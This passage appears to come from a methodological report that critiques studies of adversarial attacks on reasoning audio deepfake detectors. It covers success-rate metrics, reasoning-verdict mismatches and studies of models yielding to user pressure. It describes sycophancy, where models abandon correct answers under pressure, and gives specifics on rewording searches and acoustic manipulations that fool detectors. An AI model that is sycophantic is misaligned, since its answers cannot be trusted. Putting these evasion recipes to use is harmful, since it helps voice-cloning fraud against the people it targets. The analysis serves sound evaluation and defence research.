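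Under noise, about 63% of Phi-4's comments supported the true label, but only 49% of its verdicts were right. Nguyen and Le describe dissonance as a "silent alarm" that can warn an examiner after the verdict has failed. This case partly supports them, but the alarm is far from reliable because 59% of the comments on wrong verdicts still supported the error. Since an examiner doesn't know which verdicts are wrong, there would also be false alarms, because comments contradicted about 14% of the right ones.

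### Granite 3.3: the reasons fail before the verdict

In the American female voice, rewording reversed 40.7% of Granite 3.3's correct verdicts. Coherence fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, but dissonance also fell, from 16.2% to 8.2%. If the extra incoherence had come from wrong verdicts, dissonance would have risen.

Coherence fell only on correct verdicts, from 85% to 50%. When Granite still labelled a reworded recording "fake", half of its comments argued that the voice was human. On wrong verdicts, coherence rose from 84% to 92%. Overall, the attack affected the reasons more than the verdicts. The share of comments supporting "real" rose from 17% to 67%, while the share of "real" verdicts rose from 3% to 42%.

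Neither ASR nor dissonance counts cases where the verdict stays right but the explanation for it is misleading, because both measures count only wrong verdicts. These cases would still matter to a forensic examiner.

### Using the formula to check published results

The formula can also show when figures don't fit together. For example, Granite's published results for the American male voice under attack are 40.5% OC, 97.0% ASR, 68.5% coherence and 10.3% dissonance.

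1. If wrong verdicts stayed wrong, accuracy under attack was 40.5% × 3.0% = 1.2%, and the error rate was 98.8%.
2. With a dissonance of 10.3%, the comments on wrong verdicts contribute 98.8% × 89.7% = 88.6% to coherence.
3. Coherence therefore has to be at least 88.6%, even if no comment on a right verdict supports it. The published figure is 20 points lower.

There are several possible causes:

- One of the published figures may be a misprint.
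- The researchers may have calculated coherence and dissonance on different sets of recordings, for example all recordings for one and only successful attacks for the other.
- Outputs without a readable verdict may count in one measure but not the other.
- The attack may have turned many wrong verdicts right. To satisfy the formula, this would have to be true of at least 38% of Granite's original errors, and every comment on a right verdict would have to contradict it.

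The published figures don't show which of these is the cause.

The tables give clean and attacked results for 28 combinations of model and attack, covering Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4, Gemma and Granite. Of these 56 sets of figures, 55 satisfy the formula. A wrong figure can easily pass this test, however, because it requires only that coherence on right verdicts lie between 0% and 100%.

### The correlation between coherence and dissonance

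Nguyen and Le report a correlation of −0.79 between coherence and dissonance (p < 0.001). They interpret it as a trade-off like that between precision and recall, in which a model either explains its decisions coherently or signals its errors through contradictions, but can't do both well.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. A contradiction on a wrong verdict raises dissonance and lowers coherence, because both measures count it. Suppose several detectors each have a 50% error rate and 90% coherence on right verdicts. If their dissonance is 10%, 30% and 50%, their overall coherence is 90%, 80% and 70%. The correlation is −1 because the detectors differ only in dissonance. When every verdict is wrong, coherence equals 1 − dissonance, as in Gemma's attacked results for the American female voice, where coherence is 95.3% and dissonance is 4.7%.

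The correlation isn't entirely automatic, since coherence on right verdicts could vary enough to hide it. A fairer test of the trade-off compares dissonance with coherence on right verdicts only, because no output counts in both. This is possible for 26 of the 28 attacked combinations, excluding Gemma's American female voice, which has no right verdicts left, and Granite's American male row, which is inconsistent. The correlation is about zero, with a 95% margin of about 0.39 either way. At least in this small sample, models whose errors contained more contradictions were no less coherent when they were right.

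The reported correlation also depends heavily on one model. Recalculating it across all 28 attacked combinations gives the same value, −0.79, but it weakens to −0.39 without Gemma's three acoustic results, where dissonance ranges from 55.6% to 78.2%.

### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) examines cases in which a model's reasoning reached the right answer but its final answer was wrong. As in the same researchers' study of multi-turn attacks, the model answered a question and then faced eight challenges, none with new evidence.

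In one example, a model was asked where tonsillar tissue is found. When it was then asked "Are you sure?", it worked through the options again and correctly concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but gave D as its final answer.

The main model was Qwen3-32B, whose thinking mode writes reasoning in a separate block before the answer. Li and colleagues ran it with and without this mode on 700 general-knowledge questions from MT-Consistency and 700 harder ones from MMLU-Pro. For each question the model initially answered correctly, they found the first later round with a wrong answer. They then gave a judge model the reasoning from that round, without the question or the correct answer, to extract the option the reasoning reached. The share of these first wrong answers whose reasoning reached the correct option is the same measure as dissonance, except that it excludes later rounds.

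The last two columns are counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions | Thinking mode | First flips | Reasoning still right | Right reasoning, count | Wrong or unclear reasoning, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 67 | 50.7% | 34 | 33 |
| MT-Consistency | off | 179 | 12.8% | 23 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 40 | 50.0% | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 82 | 14.6% | 12 | 70 |

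On MT-Consistency, thinking mode raised the share of wrong answers that had right reasoning, mostly by preventing wrong answers whose reasoning was also wrong or unclear. It removed 123 of those and added only 11 with right reasoning. Removing the 123 alone would have raised the share from 12.8% to 41% (23 of 56). Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers, but these counts support a weaker claim.

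The pattern was similar for four smaller Qwen3 models, although the difference between the two modes ranged from 14 to 67 points across the five sizes. There is little data on other models. GPT-OSS-20B, which also has a separate reasoning channel, still had right reasoning in 12 of 14 first flips on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers ran without its native thinking mode, wrote its reasoning and answer as one text and had right reasoning in 4 of 21 first flips on MT-Consistency and 2 of 9 on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, Qwen had right reasoning in 8 of 25 cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the gap is small there because the answer is the last step of the calculation.

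The judge was also Qwen3-32B, so the researchers checked its labels by giving GPT-4o the same prompt and text. For 100 outputs with right reasoning and a wrong answer, GPT-4o extracted the same option as the judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different option in one. Even if only 86% of the first flips labelled as having right reasoning were labelled correctly, the MT-Consistency figure with thinking would be about 44%, far above the 12.8% without it. The 13 unclear cases suggest that some of this reasoning was hesitant. GPT-4o found no such cases among 100 outputs where the reasoning and answer were both right.

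Li and colleagues also examined which option the model gave the highest probability immediately after its reasoning, before it wrote its answer. Among 80 outputs with correct reasoning but a wrong answer, the correct option ranked first in 84%, and its probability averaged 82% across all 80. They infer that something overrides the correct answer at the last step. Random sampling may explain some cases, because a model that gives the correct option a probability of 82% will still output another option 18% of the time. However, chance alone would not explain why the failures were concentrated where the user had suggested a specific wrong answer.

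### Why trusting the reasoning did not repair the answers

Li and colleagues tried to fix disagreements between the model's reasoning and its answer. Whenever the judge detected one, they had the model write a new answer to match its reasoning.

| Questions | Answers corrected | Answers harmed | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | 13% | 56% | −2.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 35% | −1.7 points |

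The corrected and harmed shares are proportions of the cases that triggered the repair. On GSM8K, where mismatches were rare, accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

The researchers blame the content of the reasoning. After several challenges, the reasoning mentions both the right option and the one the user suggested, so a model told to follow it may pick either. They argue that the trigger was reliable, because GPT-4o confirmed the judge's labels.

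The four groups suggest another explanation. Any mismatch triggers the repair, including wrong reasoning with a right answer. If the new answer always matched the reasoning, accuracy on a two-label task would change by b − c, so it would fall whenever wrong reasoning with a right answer was the more common mismatch. GPT-4o's check didn't cover such outputs. They may well have been common, since the test of answer probabilities covered 197 of them, compared with 80 that had right reasoning and a wrong answer. The correct option ranked first in only 1.5% of those 197, yet the model went on to give the right answer.

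For SARA's detectors, too, a disagreement between the reasons and the verdict doesn't show which to trust. Under background noise, replacing Phi-4's verdict with the label that a randomly chosen comment supports would raise accuracy by about 14 points (21 − 7). The same change would lower Granite's accuracy by about 25 points on reworded recordings in the American female voice.

Reporting the two kinds of mismatch separately would help. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images by splitting mismatches according to whether the answer was right. When the researchers began a model's reasoning with misleading text, accuracy fell and mismatches became more common.

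### When the reasons and the answer fail together

In other experiments, the reasoning and the answer usually failed together. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence, in five models that reason about images. A user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as a plain statement or an appeal to authority. Judges then decided whether the model had yielded in its reasoning and whether it had yielded in its answer. The two rates of yielding differed by only 1.39 points on average when the pressure came with the question, and by 0.77 points when it came in a later message. Islam and colleagues also report that each type of mismatch was rare, so these small differences don't hide many mismatches that cancel out.

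The judges applied different standards, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Li and colleagues. Li's judge identified only the option the reasoning reached. Islam's judges counted reasoning as sycophantic if it made concessions to the user, whether or not the answer changed. If the reasoning wavered but reached the right option, and the answer was then wrong, the case would count as a mismatch under Li's standard and possibly as a joint failure under Islam's. The models and tasks also differed.

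Islam and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning controlled the answer. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, leaving the user's wrong assertion in place. This corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers on mathematical problems, but only 31.4% on yes/no questions about pathology images. The mathematics result shows that an answer can follow the reasoning supplied, while the pathology result is closer to what Li and colleagues found.

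An attack can also cause many errors with almost no effect on coherence. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. Each model answered each version five times. The table shows the averages for prompts that asked for an explanation.

| Measure | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
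|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Consistency over five runs | 87.8% | 86.9% |

Accuracy and correct reasoning fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the passage usually caused wrong reasoning, which then led to a wrong answer. Coherence doesn't detect this change, because the reasoning and the answer agree both before and after it. Consistency here compares repeated runs of the same version, so it also misses a change that the passage causes in every run. Comparing the original and altered versions would have shown that at least 13% of the answers went from right to wrong.

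The average change in consistency also combines opposite effects. With the passage, consistency fell by 1.5 points in models that reason by default and rose by about 1.7 points in models with no reasoning mode, which repeated the same wrong answer more often.

### Detecting an attack from the reasons

Akimitsu argues that a check on the form of a response can't catch such failures, and that detecting them needs something external, such as a verified answer or an independent solver. SARA tests the more optimistic idea that the pattern of reasons and verdicts might reveal that somebody has altered a recording.

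The SARA researchers trained standard machine-learning classifiers to separate attacked from clean recordings. The inputs included the coherence of each aspect, the model's perception scores and its confidence in the verdict. F1 was 77.59% overall. The best classifier for rewording attacks scored 87.10%, and the best for acoustic attacks scored 76.97%. On data from another speech generator, F1 fell to 53.65%.

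Rewording was easier to detect than acoustic attacks, although it lowered average coherence by only 3.9 points, compared with 14.2 for acoustic attacks. An attack can therefore be detectable even when the average shift is small. One reason is that shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Under rewording, coherence rose by 22.9 points for Gemma and fell by 20.5 for Phi-4, and a classifier that works on individual outputs can use changes in both directions. It can also use combinations of features whose averages barely change.

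But the trace may be mainly in the confidence in the verdict rather than in the reasons. In SARA's regression analysis, this confidence had the largest coefficient for both attack families. It was 1.37 for rewording and 0.78 for acoustic attacks, while the largest coefficients for the coherence of any aspect were 0.23 and 0.13 in absolute size. These coefficients are comparable only if the researchers put all the features on the same scale. Training a classifier without verdict confidence would show how much the reasons contribute by themselves.

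The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because SARA doesn't give the share of test recordings that were attacked. A classifier that labels every recording "attacked" has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is that share. If half the recordings were attacked, this classifier would score 66.7%, about 11 points below SARA's overall result and 13 points above its result on the other generator. If 63% were attacked, the classifier would match SARA's overall result.

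Even the classifier that did best on rewording would raise many false alarms in practice. Its precision was 82.2% and its recall was 92.6%. If half the test recordings were attacked, it would have flagged about 20% of the clean ones. With the same error rates on a platform where one recording in 100 is attacked, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be genuine.

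## Comparing attack families

In SARA's averages, rewording looks like a stronger attack than noise and other acoustic changes. Across the five models with reasons, the mean ASR was 61.73% for rewording and 47.38% for acoustic attacks. By this report's calculation, the gap shrinks from 14 points to 10 if every originally correct verdict counts equally (57.3% against 47.3%), and to 7 points without Audio Flamingo 3. But even a gap that held under every kind of averaging would mean little if the two rates measured different things.

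### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a certain kind of input under stated conditions. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They call this comparability "conceptual coherence", which is unrelated to the coherence of a reasoning trace.

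They illustrate the problem with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. The new treatment would probably look better even if it did nothing, and a larger sample would not help. They found much the same mistake in a published comparison of two attacks on a chat model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the 31% attack had one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed.

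SARA's two rates, written out in full, estimate these quantities:

- **Rewording:** among synthetic recordings in a Kokoro voice that the detector labels correctly, the share for which a search guided by the detector finds a new sentence that it labels "real".
- **Acoustic attacks:** among ASVspoof 2019 recordings that the detector labels correctly, the share that a randomly chosen corruption causes it to mislabel.

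The attack families that SARA compares differ in their starting recordings, how the change is chosen and the number of tries, and probably also in their classes of recording. Their results are therefore not comparable. SARA's measurements are less of a problem, because no judge has to decide whether a verdict is wrong, although small denominators distort some of the rates.

### The clean recordings differ

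The acoustic attacks start from speech in ASVspoof 2019, the dataset on which the researchers trained the models. The rewording attack starts from speech newly synthesised with Kokoro. Original accuracy (OC) on the Kokoro speech varies widely. When the models give reasons, it ranges from 40.5% for Granite 3.3 with the American male voice to 99.5% for Phi-4-multimodal with the British male voice.

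In SARA's results, ASR doesn't correct for such differences, even though it counts only verdicts that were right before the attack. Across the 20 combinations of model and voice with reasons, the correlation between OC and ASR is −0.81 (calculated here), so rewording tended to work better on voices that the model already had trouble recognising. Phi-4 had an ASR of 20.5% with the British male voice and 94.7% with the American female voice, where its OC was only 72.8%. This 74-point difference, for one model and one attack, is about five times the gap between the attack families.

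A likely reason is that a model that mislabels many recordings in a voice is also unsure about the ones it gets right, so a small change is enough to flip those labels. If so, the rewording ASR partly measures how well the models recognise Kokoro. Adding noise to the same Kokoro recordings would show how much of the gap comes from the voices, but SARA doesn't include this test.

One of the 20 results may also be a copying error. For Qwen2-Audio and the American male voice, SARA lists the same OC (98.9%) and ASR (52.1%) with and without reasons. The model's other three ASRs with reasons are between 19.5% and 28.1%.

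### The acoustic tests probably included genuine speech

In the 2025 rewording study, Nguyen and colleagues attacked only fake speech. Wu and colleagues, whose acoustic manipulations SARA adapted, also altered only fakes and counted how many the detector then accepted as real. SARA doesn't specify which classes its acoustic tests used, but the clean results allow an estimate. Take Granite 3.3 with reasons:

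1. Nguyen and Le report that it labelled 96.11% of the ASVspoof 2019 test set correctly, so its errors made up 3.89% of the set. Its F1 score for genuine speech was 78.39%.
2. F1 equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors), so correctly labelled genuine recordings made up about 7.1% of the set.
3. About 10.3% of the ASVspoof 2019 test set is genuine. Granite therefore recognised about 68% of the genuine recordings and 99% of the fakes.
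4. Its OC in the acoustic tests was 82.1%. A random sample of fakes alone would give about 99%, genuine speech alone about 68%, and equal numbers of both about 84%.

An even mix also fits most of the other results. For the four models in Nguyen and Le's version of the study, with and without reasons, it predicts six of the eight OC values to within two points. The exceptions are Phi-4 with reasons, off by 3 points, and Gemma 3n with reasons, off by about 18. The acoustic tests probably used roughly equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings, unlike the training traces.

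This would change what the acoustic ASR means. On an even mix of real and fake recordings, an accurate detector that starts giving every altered recording the same label has an ASR of about 50%, whichever label it is. Of SARA's 15 acoustic ASRs with reasons, 11 lie between 44.8% and 51.1%. That may be a coincidence, but if the models had begun to call every altered recording "fake", the acoustic attacks would have an ASR of 0% at disguising synthetic voices, which is the purpose of the rewording attack.

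Wu and colleagues' results make this possibility more plausible. When they stretched or compressed fake recordings in time, all four existing detectors became better at catching them. RawNet2, for instance, accepted 4.60% of the unaltered fakes as real but fewer than 0.5% of the stretched ones. The researchers suggest that stretching leaves artefacts similar to those in synthetic speech. In genuine recordings, such artefacts could cause false alarms, which SARA would count as successful attacks. Separate ASRs for genuine and fake recordings would show whether this happened.

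### Search against fixed corruption

SARA's rewording attack is a search, while its acoustic attacks are fixed corruptions. A fair comparison would need to test both rewording and acoustic attacks in each form.

| | Fixed change | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | mean ASR of 47.4% | not in SARA |
| Rewording | not in SARA | mean ASR of 61.7% |

The search itself gives rewording an advantage, since AASIST-2 misclassified at most 5.7% of recordings after a single random synonym swap in the 2025 study. This figure can't fill the missing cell, because AASIST-2 is a different detector and a single random swap is a very weak attack.

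The choice of search algorithm also favours rewording attacks. Nguyen and Le chose the TextFooler algorithm over alternatives such as PWWS and BERTAttack because it had a high success rate in preliminary tests, but they adopted the acoustic recipes from earlier work without a similar selection.

Attackers can also search among acoustic changes, as Müller and colleagues do to test their company's own detector. Data from Wu and colleagues suggest how much such a search could help. RawNet2 accepted an average of 7.3% of the altered fakes as real across 33 manipulation settings (calculated here). It accepted about 37% under the most effective single setting, which cut the volume to a tenth, and 86% under the most effective pair, which also added white noise. These figures use the same setting for every recording, so a search that chose separately for each recording could succeed even more often.

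Even a very small search could reverse SARA's ranking. An attacker could apply each of the three acoustic recipes once to every recording and keep whichever version worked. For each model, the success rate would then be at least as high as that of its most damaging recipe, which averages 51.8% across the models. If the three recipes succeeded independently, the average rate would be 86%, far above the rate for rewording, but they are unlikely to be independent. If all three made the models answer "fake", the models would misclassify the same genuine recordings each time, and the rate would stay near 50%.

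### Attempt budgets

An attempt budget is the number of tries or model calls that an attack may use on one input. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 5% chance of success per try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. TextFooler often uses more than 20. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that it made an average of 77 queries per sentence against a classifier of film reviews. If those were 77 independent tries, a corruption that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once 98% of the time. TextFooler makes fewer real tries than this because some of its queries only rank the words, but the acoustic recipes apparently had just one try.

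An attack's average success rate per try isn't enough to predict how often it succeeds over repeated tries. Two detectors could both have an average rate of 5%. If every recording has a 5% chance on the first detector, at least one of 20 tries succeeds on 64% of the recordings. If a tenth of the recordings have a 50% chance on the second and the rest have none, that figure is only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect in a language model. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

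Their experiments also show why an attack with many tries needs a baseline with the same number. When they repeated 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88% on the same model, with a similar number of tries and a different judge. For a deepfake detector, a suitable baseline would be random rewordings, using as many queries as the attack's search.

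*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on language models, allowing each the same number of calls to the target, and found that the ranking changed with that number. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that requiring a success verdict in all ten repeated judgements lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but did not change the order of the attacks.

Researchers can plot attack success against the number of queries instead of choosing one query budget. An acoustic attacker could test a dozen noises before a rewording search finishes ranking the words in a sentence. Noise might therefore succeed more often at small budgets and rewording at large ones, in which case neither family is stronger in general.

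Which part of the curve matters depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with a copy of the detector can query it without limit, while a commercial service can charge for queries or block an account that sends many similar recordings. An attacker may also search for a successful attack on one detector and then use it against another. Chouldechova and colleagues treat such transfer attacks as a separate condition, because an attack that succeeds on the first detector may fail on the second.

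### The ranking reverses with other training data

In SARA's main experiment, Qwen2-Audio generated the reasoning traces used to train all the models. In the study's replication, Audio Flamingo 3 generated the training data for the other four models. The table shows the ASRs with reasons in both experiments. The averages are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Acoustic, main | Rewording, main | Acoustic, replication | Rewording, replication |
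|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 45.7% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 3.9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 46.1% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 49.1% | 82.8% | 85.7% | 93.1% |
| Granite 3.3 | 49.7% | 51.8% | 48.5% | 16.3% |
| Mean of the four | 47.7% | 54.7% | 57.5% | 31.3% |

Rewording led by 7 points in the main experiment and trailed by 26 in the replication. Both used the same attack families, so the ranking depends at least partly on how the researchers trained the detectors.

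Gemma raises both average ASRs in the replication, where it labelled only 50.8% of the clean ASVspoof recordings correctly. That is no better than guessing if the classes were evenly mixed. The other three models' mean acoustic ASR was almost the same in both experiments, at 47% and 48%, while their mean rewording ASR fell from 45% to 11%.

Better recognition of the Kokoro voices may explain this fall. In the replication, Granite's OC on them rose from 83.6% to 99.5%, and Phi-4's from 91.8% to 98.9%. If rewording mainly succeeds on voices that a model barely recognises, it should become less effective as recognition improves. Gemma is an exception, because its ASR rose even though its OC increased from 76.4% to 92.8%. Qwen2-Audio's recognition had little room to improve, but its ASR still fell from 31.5% to 3.9%, so the quality of the new traces may have had other effects.

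The main experiment can be misleading even for one model. In it, Phi-4 appeared 6 points more vulnerable to rewording than to acoustic attacks, but after training on the other traces, it was 42 points more vulnerable to acoustic attacks. Comparing the attack families therefore requires several training sets as well as several models.

### Coherence and dissonance by family

SARA's average drop in coherence was much smaller under rewording than under acoustic attacks, but the results for the individual models do not support the conclusion that rewording leaves the reasoning mostly intact. The table shows the shifts in percentage points, with a dash where the replication did not include the model.

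| Model | Acoustic, main | Rewording, main | Acoustic, replication | Rewording, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | −8.2 | −7.3 | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | −13.1 | −20.5 | −5.6 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3n | −27.4 | +22.9 | +27.9 | +7.1 |
| Granite 3.3 | −14.6 | −18.4 | −10.0 | −2.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −7.8 | +3.7 | – | – |
| Mean | −14.2 | −3.9 | +1.7 | +1.7 |

In the main experiment, Phi-4 and Granite lost more coherence under rewording than under acoustic attacks, but Gemma's large rise offsets most of their losses in the average. Without Gemma, the averages are −10.9 points for acoustic attacks and −10.6 for rewording, so Gemma accounts for nearly all of the difference between the families. The average absolute shifts are also close, at 14.2 points for acoustic attacks and 14.6 for rewording.

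Gemma has the opposite effect in the replication. The two averages are equal, but the other three models lost 7.1 points on average under acoustic attacks and almost nothing under rewording. For these three models, the replication supports the claim that rewording damages coherence less than acoustic attacks do, but the main experiment does not. However, rewording also reversed far fewer of their verdicts in the replication, so the difference in error rates may explain some of the difference in coherence.

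Nguyen and Le report that acoustic attacks trigger significantly more dissonance than rewording does. They describe the failures caused by acoustic attacks as "panic", in which the classifier's reasons contradict its wrong verdict, and those caused by rewording as "rationalization", in which the reasons support it.

Average dissonance across the four models was 40.3% under acoustic attacks and 16.0% under rewording. But it was already 40.8% on the clean ASVspoof recordings used for the acoustic attacks and 18.0% on the clean Kokoro voices used for rewording (all four averages calculated here). Neither family changed the average by more than about 2 points, so the 24-point gap between them comes almost entirely from the recordings. Acoustic attacks had opposite effects on individual models, raising dissonance by 19 points for Phi-4 and lowering it by 17 for Qwen2-Audio. Some of the clean figures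 are also based on very few errors.

Comparing dissonance fairly would therefore require the same clean recordings for both families, as for ASR. Comparing changes from each family's own baseline is better than comparing levels under attack, but it only partly solves the problem, because a model whose dissonance starts at 4% has little room to fall and one that starts at 83%, as Gemma's did on ASVspoof, has little room to rise.

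### Whether the altered input is still a fair test

An attack can achieve a high success rate by making changes that it should not be allowed to make. Morris and colleagues examined this problem in 2020 for two attacks that replace words with synonyms, one of them TextFooler, the algorithm that SARA later used. They proposed four kinds of limit on a text attack:

- The new text keeps the meaning of the original.
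- It contains no new grammatical errors.
- It shares enough characters with the original.
- It does not look altered to a reader.

Which limits apply depends on the attacker's purpose. A student who wants to fool a plagiarism checker, for example, needs correct grammar.

The researchers asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average rating was 3.28, below the minimum of 4 they had set. One review called a film "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier whose output changes from positive to negative after such an edit may well be correct. In half of the cases, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

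A stricter version of the attack required each replacement word to be much closer in meaning to the original word, the whole sentence to stay closer to the original sentence, and the grammar checker to accept the result. Across five datasets, the attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 points, from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Most of the drop came from the limit on individual words. Removing that limit brought the success rate back up to 53–87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by no more than about 2 points.

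The low figures may understate how vulnerable the classifiers were. A strict similarity threshold rejects some good synonyms along with the bad ones, so the search has fewer valid sentences to try. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan and colleagues instead let the attack run and discarded invalid successes afterwards. This roughly halved one model's ASR, a smaller drop than in the 2020 study, but the tasks and models differ, so comparing the drops does not show which method is more accurate.

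Unequal limits can also reverse a ranking of attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, the other attack in the 2020 study, but it allowed looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed at least 40 times as many queries, so the comparison did not control for query budget.

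These findings apply only partly to deepfake detection, because a synthetic recording remains fake even if its meaning changes. A change in meaning therefore doesn't invalidate a success of SARA's rewording attack, whereas it invalidated many of TextFooler's successes on film reviews. But an attacker usually needs a particular message. A cloned voice that asks a relative for money is useless if the search turns the request into something else. A looser limit on changes in meaning also lets the search try more sentences, so the limit affects the success rate even where it doesn't affect the label.

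Acoustic attacks need their own limits. Wu and colleagues left out pitch shifting and masking parts of the sound because these could make the voice unnatural or hard to recognise. SARA uses only their types of manipulation but changes some of the strengths. Its background sounds can be much louder, as the next calculation shows, while its volume changes are milder. It multiplies the amplitude by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which excludes the factor of 0.1 that was so effective against RawNet2. At 0.5, RawNet2 accepted fewer fakes than it did at the original volume.

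### Whether noise and rewording can share a scale

Researchers measure the strength of added noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log10(power of the speech / power of the noise)

Wu and colleagues added background sounds such as rain at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, which means the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. SARA draws a ratio between 5 and 20 dB. At 5 dB, the speech has only about three times the power of the noise, so SARA's loudest sounds have about 30 times as much power, relative to the speech, as those Wu and colleagues used.

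Noise strength can be measured in decibels, while rewording strength is measured in other ways, such as the share of words changed or the similarity of the new sentence to the old one. These scales have no natural conversion, so a noise level of 15 dB can't be equated with a particular number of synonym substitutions.

Even within one family, a stronger attack does not always succeed more often. The table shows the share of fakes that four detectors accepted as real in Wu and colleagues' white-noise tests. The noise gets louder from left to right.

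| Detector | No noise | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.63% | 29.80% | 39.23% | 51.28% |
| RawNet2 | 4.60% | 7.44% | 10.09% | 18.00% |
| SAMO | 1.09% | 1.40% | 0.77% | 0.22% |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 0.40% | 0.13% | 0.07% |

Louder noise made attacks more successful against Res-TSSDNet and RawNet2 but less successful against AASIST, which seems to treat noise as a sign that audio is fake. Some changes, such as fades, have no obvious measure of strength. When fakes were faded in or out over half their length, AASIST accepted 1.23% of them with a logarithmic fade and 31.22% with a half-sine fade. SARA reports only one attack success rate for each recipe, so a different range of settings could give a different rate.

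A curve of success rate against attack strength is more informative than a single rate because it shows how much noise an attack needs and whether more noise helps. Researchers can draw one curve for noise and another for rewording, but the horizontal axes differ, so the curves do not show which family is stronger. Plotting success against the number of queries gives both families the same axis, but researchers must still decide how strong a change to allow in each.

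Researchers could use human ratings to decide which noise level to compare with which similarity limit. Morris and colleagues mixed altered and unaltered sentences and asked people to identify which were altered. People were right 69.2% of the time for the original TextFooler and 58.8% for the tightened version, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers could run the same test with recordings, find a noise level and a similarity limit at which people detect the changes equally often, and compare the two attack families at those settings.

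However, the result would depend on what the listeners know. Rain in the background would stand out in a studio interview but not in a voicemail. A listener who has never heard the original sentence can't notice a good rewording. Requiring attacks to be equally detectable would therefore permit extensive rewording but very little noise. That comparison is fair for an attacker who must avoid suspicion, but a developer who wants a detector to work on bad telephone lines has to test loud noise whether or not people notice it.

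The remaining option is to measure the worst case over all families, counting a recording as safe only if the detector labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose a detector labels 100 recordings correctly, noise reverses 40 of these verdicts, rewording reverses 50, and 30 recordings are in both groups. The worst-case ASR is 60%, because 60 recordings fail under at least one family. Of these, 20 fail only under rewording, so a defence that stopped every rewording attack but had no effect on noise would still leave an ASR of 40%.

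These counts are more useful to a defender than a ranking of the families, but they require both families to start from the same recordings. SARA's results cannot provide them because its noise and rewording tests use different speech. Adding attacks can raise the worst-case rate but never lower it, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the attacks, limits and budgets are the same. Random variation in the verdicts also raises the rate, so it needs a control with an equal number of harmless versions of each recording.

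## Comparing models

Papers that test several models often rank them by attack success rate (ASR). This ranking can be misleading even if every figure is exact, because each model's ASR is measured only on the inputs it labelled correctly before the attack, and those inputs differ between models.

Suppose a test set has 600 easy and 400 hard inputs. Models A and B both label all the easy inputs correctly, but A also labels 300 of the hard ones correctly, while B labels none of them correctly. An attack reverses 10% of each model's correct verdicts on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones, and wrong verdicts stay wrong.

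| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Easy verdicts reversed | 60 | 60 |
| Hard verdicts reversed | 150 | 0 |
| ASR | 23.3% (210 / 900) | 10% (60 / 600) |
| Accuracy under attack (AUA) | 69% | 54% |
| ASR on inputs that both label correctly | 10% | 10% |

A does as well as B on the easy inputs, and after the attack it still classifies 150 hard inputs correctly, while B classifies none correctly. B looks more than twice as robust by attack success rate (ASR) only because it had no correct verdicts on hard inputs for the attack to change.

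### Restricting the comparison to shared inputs

Calculating both ASRs on only the recordings that both models label correctly removes this distortion, because neither ASR then includes harder cases than the other. It also gives a matched pair of results for each recording, which makes statistical tests more sensitive.

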